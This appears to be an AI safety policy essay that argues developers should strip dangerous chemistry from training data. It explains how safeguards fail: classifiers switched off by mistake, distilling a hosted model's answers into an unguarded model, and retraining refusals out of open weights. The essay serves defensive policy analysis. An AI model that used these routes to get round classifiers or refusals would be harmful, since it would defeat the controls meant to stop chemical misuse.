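The best practical argument for keeping dangerous chemistry out of a model's training is that people forget to turn safeguards on. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon classifiers were off, a lapse that didn't take a clever attacker. A model that never learned the dangerous chemistry would have been safer in that situation even if nobody noticed the mistake.

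Distillation weakens the claim too. Someone who collects enough of a hosted model's answers can train another model on them and release it without adequate safeguards. Classifiers should keep most explicitly hazardous chemistry out of those answers, but the new model could still gain considerable general chemical skill. Anthropic has made this harder by preventing new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation and still retaining the record of Claude's reasoning, which blocks one well-known distillation technique.

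A developer can probably put off data repair until its next model if its current model is closed, its weights are well secured, and its chemistry classifiers have withstood serious attacks by chemists. It shouldn't assume that it meets these conditions, because most of the published evidence that classifiers work is about biology and cybersecurity.

Most of a deployed system's safeguards don't carry over to an open-weight model. Only the refusals are built into the weights, and OpenAI's researchers trained nearly all of those out of gpt-oss. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but users can choose not to run it. When people run the model on their own computers, there are no accounts to ban and the developer can't review their conversations. A hosting company that offers the model may add its own checks, but these only guard against misuse by its own customers.

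An open-weight developer can therefore skip the repair only if the model passes the hostile-retraining test, as judged by chemists. If the model fails, the developer can still offer it as a hosted service behind classifiers and withhold the weights until a repaired version passes.
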